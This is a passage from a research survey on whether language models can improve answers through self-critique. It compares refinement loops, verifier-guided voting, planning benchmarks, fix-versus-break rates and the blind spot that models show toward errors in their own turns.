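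The GPQA figure is suspect because the models' first answers were right only 18.6% of the time, while guessing would score 25% on GPQA's normal four-option format. A poor first prompt or a problem with how the program read the answers could explain the low first score, which would make any second attempt look good. On the other five sets, Self-Refine's gains were between 1.1 and 8.2 points.

Reflexion showed the sharpest contrast between inside and outside feedback. Without external tools, it lowered the average score on HotpotQA by 11.2 points and on GSM8K by 18.8. With tools, it raised those averages by 7.2 and 3.4 points. Tie and colleagues note that Reflexion was designed around outside signals, so the run without tools is partly a test of the method without its main component. Self-Refine, which used no tools, gained more on GSM8K than any method that used them.

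The strongest evidence for self-critique in this study is how rarely it made right answers wrong. On the three hardest sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with CoVe corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed only 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

Tie and colleagues also measured token use on 150 competition mathematics problems. A plain answer took 791 tokens on average and was right 68.5% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning took 1,804 tokens and scored 69.5%, while CoVe took 2,019 tokens and scored 75.0%. Checking with CoVe beat step-by-step reasoning of similar length by 5.5 points, or about eight problems, which is encouraging but could be chance. The comparison didn't include self-consistency, although taking a vote among three plain answers would have used only slightly more tokens than CoVe.

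Models that already reason at length had less to gain. DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from an earlier model's long reasoning, scored about the same as before on most test sets and took longer.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) accounted for computation more carefully in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. They paired a small model that writes solutions with a larger verifier, trained separately to judge whether each step is correct. The verifier provides a stronger signal than self-critique, at least on the mathematics it was trained on, but it still makes mistakes. The table shows average accuracy over five sets of questions and estimated computation for one mathematics problem, in trillions of operations.

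| Method | Accuracy (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 47.9 | 2.1 |
| Plain vote over 5 answers | 53.0 | 9.1 |
| Plain vote over 25 answers | 56.2 | 44.6 |
| Vote over 5 answers, weighted by the verifier | 54.5 | 52.0 |
| Vote over 25 answers, weighted by the verifier | 59.4 | 253.1 |
| Search that keeps the steps the verifier rates highest | 46.0 | 338.9 |
| Verifier-guided sampling, then a vote over 5 answers | 63.1 | 290.2 |

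With five answers each, the weighted vote beats the plain vote by 1.5 points. But running the verifier takes far more computation than writing the answers, and a plain vote over 25 answers scores higher with slightly less total computation. Whether the verifier helps can therefore depend on whether methods are compared at equal numbers of answers or equal computation. At the largest budgets, the best methods with a verifier score higher than a plain vote over 25 answers. The comparison doesn't include a plain vote with that much computation, which would need well over 100 answers.

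The search method used about 160 times as much computation as a single answer and did worse. It did raise accuracy from 70.6% to 77.4% on MATH, which resembles the verifier's training data, but on science questions accuracy fell from 56.0% to 44.8%. A program that always keeps the highest-rated step will also keep steps that the verifier overrates, and a longer search will come across more of them.

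Fadeeva and colleagues got their best results by relying less on any single judgement from the verifier. At each step, their program samples possible continuations and accepts each with a probability that depends on the verifier's ratings. It then takes a vote over several complete solutions. A refinement loop that stops as soon as the model approves its own answer can end on a wrong answer because of one bad judgement.

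### Planning, where the results reversed

In Blocksworld, a standard planning test, a hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks and a table. The planner has to list the moves that turn one arrangement into another. Each move has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Anyone can check a plan by following its moves in order, so self-critique ought to do well here.

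Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, gave GPT-4 100 of these problems. It solved 40 on the first attempt and 55 when it could criticise its own plans for up to 15 rounds. When the criticism came from VAL, a program that checks plans exactly, GPT-4 solved 88. In the self-critique runs, 45 final plans were invalid, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of them.

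That result exaggerates how readily GPT-4 approves plans, because the loop stops at the first approval, so the final plans are mostly ones it had approved. Stechly and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, tested GPT-4's judgement on 500 plans and found that it approved 18.6% of the invalid ones. Even that rate is enough to make a loop unreliable. If each invalid plan has an 18.6% chance of approval, independently of the others, the chance that GPT-4 approves at least one of five is 64%.

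Stechly and colleagues tried three other tasks, and self-critique lowered GPT-4's score on all of them. The score fell from 5% to 3% on the Game of 24 and from 16% to 2% on graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours. It fell from 4% to zero on Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the Blocksworld puzzle with misleading names. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so the loop kept discarding them.

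Skeptics of self-critique dispute the premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one, at least for language models. The premise is true of algorithms, but it needn't apply to a model that answers largely by retrieving something similar from its training.

An exact checker raised the scores on every task, often even when it gave no explanation of its verdict. When a program asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times and stopped once the checker accepted an answer, accuracy reached 28% on the Game of 24 and 40% on graph colouring. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making enough guesses and reliably checking whether each one is correct.

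Their Blocksworld figures fit that conclusion less well. GPT-4 solved 68% of problems with 15 fresh guesses and 60% when the feedback was only "right" or "wrong", but 87% when the checker identified the first error. Self-critique also beat self-consistency, by 55% to 42%. Self-consistency relies on voting, which probably helps little with plans because several different plans can be correct, and that splits the vote.

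Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, tested self-critique on Blocksworld again, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and got a very different result. Self-critique raised the share of correct plans from 49.8% to 85.5%. A majority vote over five critiques of each plan raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the model reached with an exact checker.

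Their critique prompt required the model to go through every move without skipping any. For each one, the model had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held, and write down the state of the blocks afterwards.

One of their examples starts with block 5 on block 2, block 2 on block 1 and block 1 on block 4, with block 3 alone on the table. The goal is to have block 3 on block 2 and block 2 on block 5, with block 1 still on block 4. The model's first plan puts block 3 on block 2 too early, and its ninth move is to pick up block 2. The model checks that move against the state it has written down, finds that block 3 is in the way, and rejects the plan.

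The second plan fails for a similar reason. The third solves the puzzle in six moves but then tries to pick up block 1 from the table when it isn't there, and the check catches that too. As with 8,051, the answer could always be worked out from the rules and the starting position, and the model found its mistakes by working through them.

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critique prompt, using 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks.

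| Critique prompt | First plan correct (%) | After ten rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, three-step procedure, every move | 55.7 | 79.5 |
| Without the rules | 56.0 | 74.4 |
| Without the rules or the procedure | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| Only a request to verify the plan step by step | 56.1 | 57.5 |

Nearly all of the gain depended on making the model check every move. The gain almost disappeared with the vaguest prompt, the one closest to what Valmeekam and colleagues had used.

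The researchers also ran Stechly and colleagues' critique prompts on Gemini. With the problems in ordinary English and the simpler prompt, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 19.2%. With the problems in a formal planning language and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. The same model could therefore reproduce either the earlier poor results or much of the newer improvement, depending on the prompts.

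Results also depend on the model. GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%, but Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, didn't improve on Blocksworld. Harder problems also limited the gain. On a difficult set of delivery-planning problems, Gemini improved from 18.9% to 32.8%, and reached only 38.8% even with an exact checker.

These results are evidence against the claim that useful feedback must come from outside, though they don't meet all of Kamoi and colleagues' conditions. The first prompt told the model to write only the plan, while the critique prompt told it to track every block. Some of the gain may come from letting the model write out the states, which it could have done while planning.

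Bohnet and colleagues didn't compare their method with sampling several plans using the same number of model calls, about six per problem. But a vote over 15 plans had raised GPT-4's score on Blocksworld by only two points, so simple voting is unlikely to explain a gain of more than 35 points.

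## Can a model tell which of its answers are wrong?

To correct an answer, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty part and fix it. Bohnet and colleagues' planning model could do all three when it checked every move, but we can't tell from the score for its final plans which of the three is hardest. Several researchers have therefore measured them separately.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

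Suppose four people each buy a $12 ticket at a 25% discount and together pay a single $3 booking fee. The tickets cost $48 before the discount and $36 after it, so the total is $39. In its draft, a model gets the $48 right but calculates the discount as $10, so it answers $41.

If the model misses the error, it approves the solution and the answer stays at $41. If it detects a problem but attributes it to the booking fee, it might drop the fee and answer $38. If it identifies the right step but recalculates the discount as $14, it answers $37. A reader would have to check the critique to tell whether a change from $41 to another wrong figure came from picking the wrong step or from correcting the right step badly.

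A model can also object to a correct answer of $39 and replace it, which from outside looks like a right answer becoming wrong. Or it can start with a wrong answer and reach $39 by solving the problem again, without noticing its mistake.

Some apparent corrections change an answer's format but not its reasoning. A grading program may reject a right answer that it can't parse, and if the second pass puts the number in the required place, the change counts as a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) therefore separates changes in content from changes in format.

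### The break-even rule

The fix rate f depends on noticing, locating and repairing errors, while the break rate b depends on how often the model objects to right answers and then spoils them. As before, a is the accuracy of the first drafts, and revision helps only if it fixes more answers than it breaks:

```
(1 − a)f > ab
       f > a(f + b)
       a < f / (f + b)
```

The last line gives the break-even accuracy. A round of revision raises scores below it and lowers scores above it.

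Suppose a critic flags 60% of wrong answers and the model repairs half of those, so f is 0.30. The critic also flags 10% of right answers and the model spoils a third of those, so b is 0.033. The break-even accuracy is 0.30 / 0.333, or 90%.

If 500 of 1,000 first answers are right, one round of self-critique fixes 150 answers and breaks about 17, which raises accuracy from 50% to 63%. If 950 are right, an equally good critic fixes only 15 and breaks about 32, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93%.

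With the same rates in every round, each round closes a third of the remaining distance to 90%:

| First accuracy (%) | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63.3 | 72.2 | 78.1 | 84.7 |
| 95 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 90.7 |

For an accurate model, reducing false alarms can help more than catching more errors. If the critic caught every wrong answer rather than 60%, the break-even accuracy would rise from 90% to about 94%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to nearly 95%.

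Catching more errors may also not help if the model can't repair them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to claims about chemistry and notes that the repair rate is near zero for an obscure fact the model never learned.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured fixes and breaks across 29 open-weight models. The table gives five of the results, with break-even accuracies calculated from Zhang's counts. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages.

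| Model and questions | First accuracy (%) | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) | Break-even accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 65 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | 92 | 86.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 94 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 87 | 88.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5 | 27.3 | 2.5 | 91 | 92.2 |

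The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones but still lost accuracy, because its initial accuracy was above its break-even point. The smaller one gained 25.5 points, but its initial score of 17.4% is suspiciously low for school-level math, and a better first prompt might have produced much of that gain.

Researchers often publish only the accuracy before and after revision. Reitich (2026) shows in *Correction and Corruption* that these figures can be too little to work out how often a model fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones. In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K test, GPT-4 ended the first round with eight fewer right answers. It could have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken 17. The published totals are therefore compatible with any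 fix rate from 0% to 100%.

### What constant rates leave out

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, published a model of repeated revision that makes the same assumption as the worked example, that f and b stay the same in every round. In the notation used here, accuracy after t rounds is

```
a_t = c − (1 − f − b)^t × (c − a_0),   where c = f / (f + b)
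```

Here a_0 is the initial accuracy and c is the level that accuracy approaches, which equals the break-even accuracy. Yang and colleagues measured the rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy in the next few. Across eight models and eight datasets, though not in every combination, the predicted curves closely matched the real ones over five rounds. When they artificially set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy at levels from 0% to 100%, its accuracy always moved towards the same final value.

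The prompt can change that limit. Asking "Are you sure?" made Llama 3 8B abandon more right answers on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell towards a lower limit. With an oracle label, the model abandons no right answers (b = 0), so the limit rises to 100%. In the worked example, a model that started at 50% accuracy would pass 90% in five rounds.

Yang and colleagues used a setup that made constant rates more likely. In each round, they gave the model only the question and its latest answer, and asked the question again. In a loop that keeps its history, such as Self-Refine, the prompt changes every round.

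Assuming constant rates also ignores differences between questions. Suppose 500 answers are wrong, and in each round the model has a 60% chance of fixing each answer in one half and no chance of fixing any in the other. It fixes 150 in the first round, a fix rate of 30%. In the second round, only 100 of the 350 remaining answers are fixable, and it fixes 60 of them. The fix rate falls to 17%, although the model's chance of fixing each remaining answer hasn't changed.

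Something similar happens to right answers in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), which uses a loop that ends when the model accepts its answer. In later rounds, the model recognised a smaller share of the right answers still in the loop, partly because the ones it readily accepts leave early, so a larger share of those remaining are ones it doubts.

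Rates measured on one mix of questions may not apply to another. Reitich found that average rates from arithmetic problems could predict accuracy poorly when the proportion of harder problems changed, and that using separate rates for each difficulty level reduced the error. The wording of the revision request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different requests, starting from the same first answers on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, while stronger pressure to switch answers added more breaks than fixes.

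The worked example also uses the same rates for the 50% model and the 95% model. In practice, the more accurate model may make different errors that are harder for it to fix.

### Whether stronger models make harder errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, on which they made 346 errors in total. For each wrong answer, Li asked the model whether its solution was correct, and separately asked it to check and correct the solution. In another test, the model also received a hint about which step was wrong, taken from its own attempt to locate the error.

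| Model | First accuracy | Errors | Noticed | Fixed without hint | Fixed with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

DeepSeek, the most accurate model, fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker models make more calculation errors that a second look can fix. According to the models' own labels, calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

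The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek made so few errors that the 95% confidence interval for its fix rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes both other models' rates. Three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The error labels don't fit the theory very well either, since calculation slips made up only 37% of Claude Haiku's errors, yet it fixed slightly more of its errors than GPT-3.5 did. In Stav and colleagues' tests, the strongest model fixed all of its few wrong answers on the SAT puzzles.

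Li tested only wrong answers, so GPT-3.5's 82% doesn't show that it can tell wrong answers from right ones. A model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%. Li also didn't measure how many right answers the models would change to wrong ones, so the results can't show whether revision raised overall accuracy. DeepSeek corrected five answers, but changing five of its 470 right answers to wrong ones would have cancelled that gain.

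Claude Haiku fixed 43 errors but identified only 15 when asked to judge its answers, so it fixed at least 28 that it had missed, probably by solving the problems again. The share of errors a model fixes is therefore poor evidence of how well it can judge its own work.

Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek fixed eight errors with them, up from five. The other two fixed about half as many as they had without hints. Since the models had guessed the error locations, a wrong hint could have led them to change a correct step.

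### What happens when the location is right

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave a model the true location of its error. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of reasoning task. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each solution for four of the tasks, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth, which involved matching brackets.

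A solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right answer. In one example, PaLM 2 sorts four words alphabetically and leaves out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step, but its final answer includes the word in the right place.

Tyen and colleagues asked five models to find the mistakes. The best, GPT-4, was right only 52.9% of the time, whereas human annotators with no special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly. When the models reasoned about each step separately instead of judging the whole solution at once, they reported mistakes in more of the solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra call gives a model another chance to report a mistake.

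They then tested repair by keeping PaLM 2's steps up to the mistake, sampling a new version of the faulty step, and letting the model finish the solution from there. For comparison, they repeated this with randomly chosen steps. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers corrected and of right answers made wrong.

| Task | Fixed, true location | Fixed, random location | Broken, true location | Broken, random location |
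|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |

When given the true location of a mistake, PaLM 2 fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as when given a random location, but it still left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected on every task. Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding mistakes, but these results show that repairing them was also hard.

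PaLM 2 also may not have been repairing anything. Samanta and colleagues point out that continuing from a correct step takes only the abilities needed to solve the problem in the first place. PaLM 2 never had to explain what was wrong with the old step.

Even when a model is given the true locations of its mistakes, correction lowers its score if its initial accuracy is above the break-even point, which is about 87% on tracking shuffled objects. Tyen and colleagues calculate that the procedure would raise a score of 50% to 68.6% but lower a score of 99% to 92.8%. The rate at which correction turns right answers wrong is a rough estimate, since it comes from three such cases out of 45.

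These results are compatible with Li's. Tyen and colleagues supplied the true error locations, while Li's models had to guess them. Tyen and colleagues also deleted the faulty step and everything after it, whereas Li's basic correction prompt showed the model its entire old solution, which may have led it to repeat the same reasoning.

Models have since become much better at finding mistakes in PaLM 2's solutions. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 located 83% to 92% of errors on four of the tasks and 64% on word sorting, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress, because GPT-4 usually did better when Tyen and colleagues had it judge each step separately. On matching brackets, for example, its score rose from 17% to 44%.

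Training a model to reason at length before answering seems to account for some of the improvement. The version of Qwen3-30B with this training located 51% of errors in word sorting, while the ordinary version located 3%. In arithmetic, both versions scored about 76%.

All of these models were checking PaLM 2's work, and a model may be more lenient with its own. In a test closer to self-correction, von Recum and colleagues interrupted nine models partway through their reasoning, inserted errors such as a false mathematical fact, and let them continue. The models usually recovered and reached the right answer, often after a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". However, another model had written the errors, and the test used only problems that all nine models had already solved. Recovering from another model's error in a problem it can solve is probably easier for a model than noticing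 its own.

### Numbered steps and the model's own verdict

Samanta and colleagues asked models to locate errors in their own solutions. They had each model write one calculation or deduction per paragraph, then numbered the paragraphs as steps. After a wrong answer, the model had to name the first step it couldn't justify from the question and the earlier steps, without solving the problem again. A program discarded that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

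The study tested eight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. In the main experiment, the program used an oracle label to identify wrong answers, and the model had up to ten rounds to fix them. Accuracy rose by 15 to 31 points.

Part of this rise comes from having many attempts, especially at the multiple-choice questions. The experiment didn't compare against attempts started from scratch under the same oracle, so it can't show how much locating the error added.

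A fairer comparison is with the same procedure on unnumbered text, where the model had to quote the faulty passage instead of giving a step number. Numbering the steps produced larger gains, but much of the advantage may come from giving the program locations it could use. It could use more than 99% of the step numbers, but it couldn't use 27% of the quotations, mostly because the model hadn't copied the text exactly. When both the step number and the quotation were usable, models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed to a place after the original error, leaving the error in place, in 25% of cases with numbered steps and 30% without.

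Locating the error accurately did matter. Samanta and colleagues used the consensus of three Claude models to identify the first error, and found that a restart was 2.7 times as likely to succeed when it began before that error. Accurate location may not explain the whole difference, since errors that are easy to locate may also be easy to fix.

Without the oracle, the models had to detect their own errors. Each model checked its solution by answering up to five separate questions, as in CoVe, and then judged whether the solution was right. The next table shows how often the models flagged their first answers and how much accuracy changed after the full procedure.

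| Model | Wrong answers flagged (%) | Right answers flagged (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 54 | 24 | −0.4 |
| Llama 8B | 76 | 32 | +1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 43 | 7 | +3.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 35 | 10 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 52 | 10 | +1.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 46 | 8 | +3.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79 | 9 | +15.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85 | 4 | +22.2 |

All eight models had some ability to tell their wrong answers from their right ones, since they flagged the wrong ones more often. Llama 8B caught more errors than Llama 70B but gained less from self-critique, probably because it also flagged about a third of its right answers. Only OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models caught most of their errors with few false alarms, and only they gained more than four points.

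Extra computation may explain much of the GPT-OSS result, since a model that reasons little at first has a lot to gain from a long check. Samanta and colleagues turned off these models' usual hidden reasoning for the initial solutions, which averaged only about 550 tokens in the oracle experiment. Checking took more than 10,000 tokens per problem.

Zhang used a small trained classifier, rather than the model's own verdict, to predict which answers needed revising. The classifier used signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer, and allowed a revision only when it predicted an improvement. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. On a causal reasoning test, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier blocked the useful revisions, so accuracy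 under selective revision stayed at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every test was independent of the classifier's training.

### When the model already knows the right answer

*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested eight small models, with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, in a setup that didn't require them to detect their own errors. After a wrong answer, the model was given its reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint of one to three sentences that would have helped it. The hint couldn't reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with only the hint to guide it.

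Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. The models retried only questions they had got wrong, so they could not change right answers to wrong ones, and the gain was small because the hints seldom worked. Telling a model only that its answer was wrong and asking again raised accuracy by an average of 2.45 points, although Igitkhanian and Arakelyan ran this comparison on only some of the combinations of models and questions. On yes-or-no questions, telling a model that its answer is wrong practically reveals the right one.

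Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. Many contained repetition, invented continuations of the problem or fragments of the instructions.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't explain its error when it knows the answer is unlikely to explain it without the answer. That is reasonable for written explanations, but their test demands more than ordinary self-correction does. The model has to explain its error in a short hint that doesn't give away the answer, then use the hint without seeing its old solution. A model could fail at this and still fix a mistake by redoing the calculation, as Claude Haiku apparently did in Li's test.

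*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared five larger models with people who had no special expertise. Both groups answered questions, then saw their answers again and could change them. On multiple-choice math, the average human score rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while no model's score changed by more than 1.4 points. When guessing a film rating from a written review, people became more accurate after revising and every model became less accurate.

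The people may have had more careless mistakes to fix, since their first guesses about the films were worse on average than any model's. But when people revised models' answers, they also nearly always improved them or did no harm.

Tao and colleagues then tested separately whether models could notice their errors and whether they could correct them. The models showed some ability to notice errors on the math questions but little on the film ratings. When told that an answer was wrong, some models found the right one more often than random reshuffling would, and others less often. This counts against Tyen and colleagues' view that finding the mistake is the main obstacle, at least as a general rule, because some models corrected poorly even when told they were wrong.

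## Why a critique repeats the error it should catch

A model may approve its own wrong answer because it doesn't know enough to see the error, as with the novelist's birth year, or because it fails to apply what it knows to its own text. The critique reads the same in both cases, since the model judges the answer to be fine.

The remedies are different, though. A model that lacks the knowledge needs a search, a test or a better-informed reviewer. If it already has the knowledge, presenting its answer differently might be enough, and that takes almost no extra work.

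### The same error in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) used these labels to separate the two explanations. In one version of the test, the user's message contained a wrong answer and the model replied to it. In the other, Tsui put the same wrong answer in the model's own turn, as if the model had just produced it, and let the model continue. If a model corrects the error in the user's turn but not in its own, it evidently has the knowledge to correct it, so the failure must have another cause.

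The simplest case is Tsui's example, in which the question 1 + 1 is given the answer 3. When this answer is in the user's message, the model objects and explains addition, but when the same words are in its own turn, it ends the turn without correcting the error.

Tsui measures the gap, which he calls the blind spot, like this:

```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn)
               / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)
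```

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn and 20% of those in its own has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot is zero if the model does equally well on both.

The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school-level math problems with a planted mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes made by a language model. Tsui ran it on 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, and the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy in percent. The last column shows accuracy when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

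| Questions | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School math | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder math | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would bring it down to about 7%. "But" and "However" also worked, though not as well. None of these words contains any information about the question, so the models must already have had enough to correct most of these errors.

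Models varied widely around the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%.

Some of the gap may come from when a model stops writing rather than from whose error it is. A model has to reply to a user's message but can end its own turn at any point, and in Tsui's examples the planted text has already reached an answer. The models may simply tend to stop there unless "Wait" prompts them to continue. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary the role label and the position in the conversation separately. In a refinement loop, the program prompts the model for a critique, so the model has to write something, and this part of the gap might disappear.

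The test also included only wrong answers, so it couldn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one. By the break-even rule, those losses could outweigh the extra corrections, as they did when Yang and colleagues asked "Are you sure?"

### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui also tested errors that the models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them when the errors were presented as a user's.

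This test covered three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and errors in mathematics and factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B had recovered from 65.2% of the planted school-math errors when they were in the user's turn, but it caught 9.9% of its own errors in one collection of math problems and 4.3% in another. Some of these problems were at olympiad level, but leaving out the two hardest sets raised the first figure only to 12.4%.

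The difference probably arises because a planted error can fall on a step that is easy for the model, whereas the model's own errors tend to fall where its knowledge is weak. If Li is right that stronger models make "deeper" errors, those may be hard for the model to detect wherever they appear in the conversation.

Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of its own errors that a model has the knowledge to catch, because a model might also fail to apply that knowledge to a user's text. That reasoning is fair, but some of the successes may be lucky second attempts. The samples are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for Qwen2.5 7B's factual errors runs from almost zero to about 10%.

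Missing knowledge could therefore account for most of the errors these small models leave uncorrected. The 64.5% figure is good evidence that models can overlook errors they know how to fix, but weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, as Tsui acknowledges.

### Leniency in judging code

Evidence from a stronger model suggests the opposite. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches (proposed changes to a program) for real software problems. The models then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the software's own tests determined whether it worked.

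The model rated its patch in one of three settings: in a new conversation where the user's message included the patch, in reply to a follow-up question after the turn containing the patch, or in the same turn in which it wrote the patch.

Khullar and colleagues evaluated the ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests is rated higher than a randomly chosen one that fails, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect ratings would score 1.

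When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up question and 0.89 in the same turn. This means that out of every 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, it rated the failing patch higher in about 1 pair in the new conversation, 8 in the follow-up and 11 in the same turn. In the last two settings, its ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones.

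These were GPT-5's own mistakes, not planted ones. In a new conversation, it could tell them from its successes almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, so it clearly had the knowledge to recognize them. But that score is surprisingly high for difficult programming problems and may not carry over to other work. Rating a patch is also easier than saying what is wrong with it and repairing it.

Telling a model who wrote a piece of code hardly changed how it rated the code. When Khullar and colleagues presented identical insecure patches in new conversations and varied only the stated author, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. The ratings depended instead on whether the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn.

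Across the models, leniency was strongest when the model had actually written the text in its turn. Placing text there wasn't enough by itself to make a model lenient. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they were in its own turn. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating code didn't reliably reduce the leniency.

### Moving a claim out of the model's own reasoning

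Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that models fail to correct their own errors mainly because of the role label, which marks where a piece of text came from. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a block marked as the model's own thinking, then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the other conditions, they also added an exact copy of the claim as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks in each.

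An answer counted as a correction only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The outside copy significantly raised the correction rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5 72B identified the wrong claim in 16.7% of arithmetic tasks when the claim was only in the model's thinking, and in 70.0% when there was a copy in memory.

Its final accuracy hardly changed, from 76.7% without the copy to 80.0% with it. Llama 3.3 70B went from naming none of the errors to naming 86.7%, while its final accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, though with so few tasks that drop could be chance. The models had usually recalculated the answer without mentioning the mistake. That is good enough for someone who wants only the answer, but a critique that leaves out the error is of little use to the next reader.

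General warnings didn't help much. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5 72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it named the claim that was wrong in 3.3% of cases. A warning about its arithmetic lowered the rate to zero. Asking it to restate and verify each intermediate result raised the rate only to 23.3%.

The outside copy also draws attention to one claim, so a program would already have to know which claim to copy. To test whether attention alone explained the gain, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's thinking, which raised the rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%. But another control weakens the role explanation, because a copy in a system message with a nonsense tag instead of "memory" reached 30.0%, slightly less than the 33.3% for a copy in plain brackets with no new role. Much of the gain seems to have come from the word "memory".

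They also dispute the importance of "Wait", because a user's message containing only the claim worked at least as well as one that began with "Wait" in 10 of the 12 combinations. This doesn't contradict Tsui, who put the word in the model's own turn, where no change of role could produce the effect.

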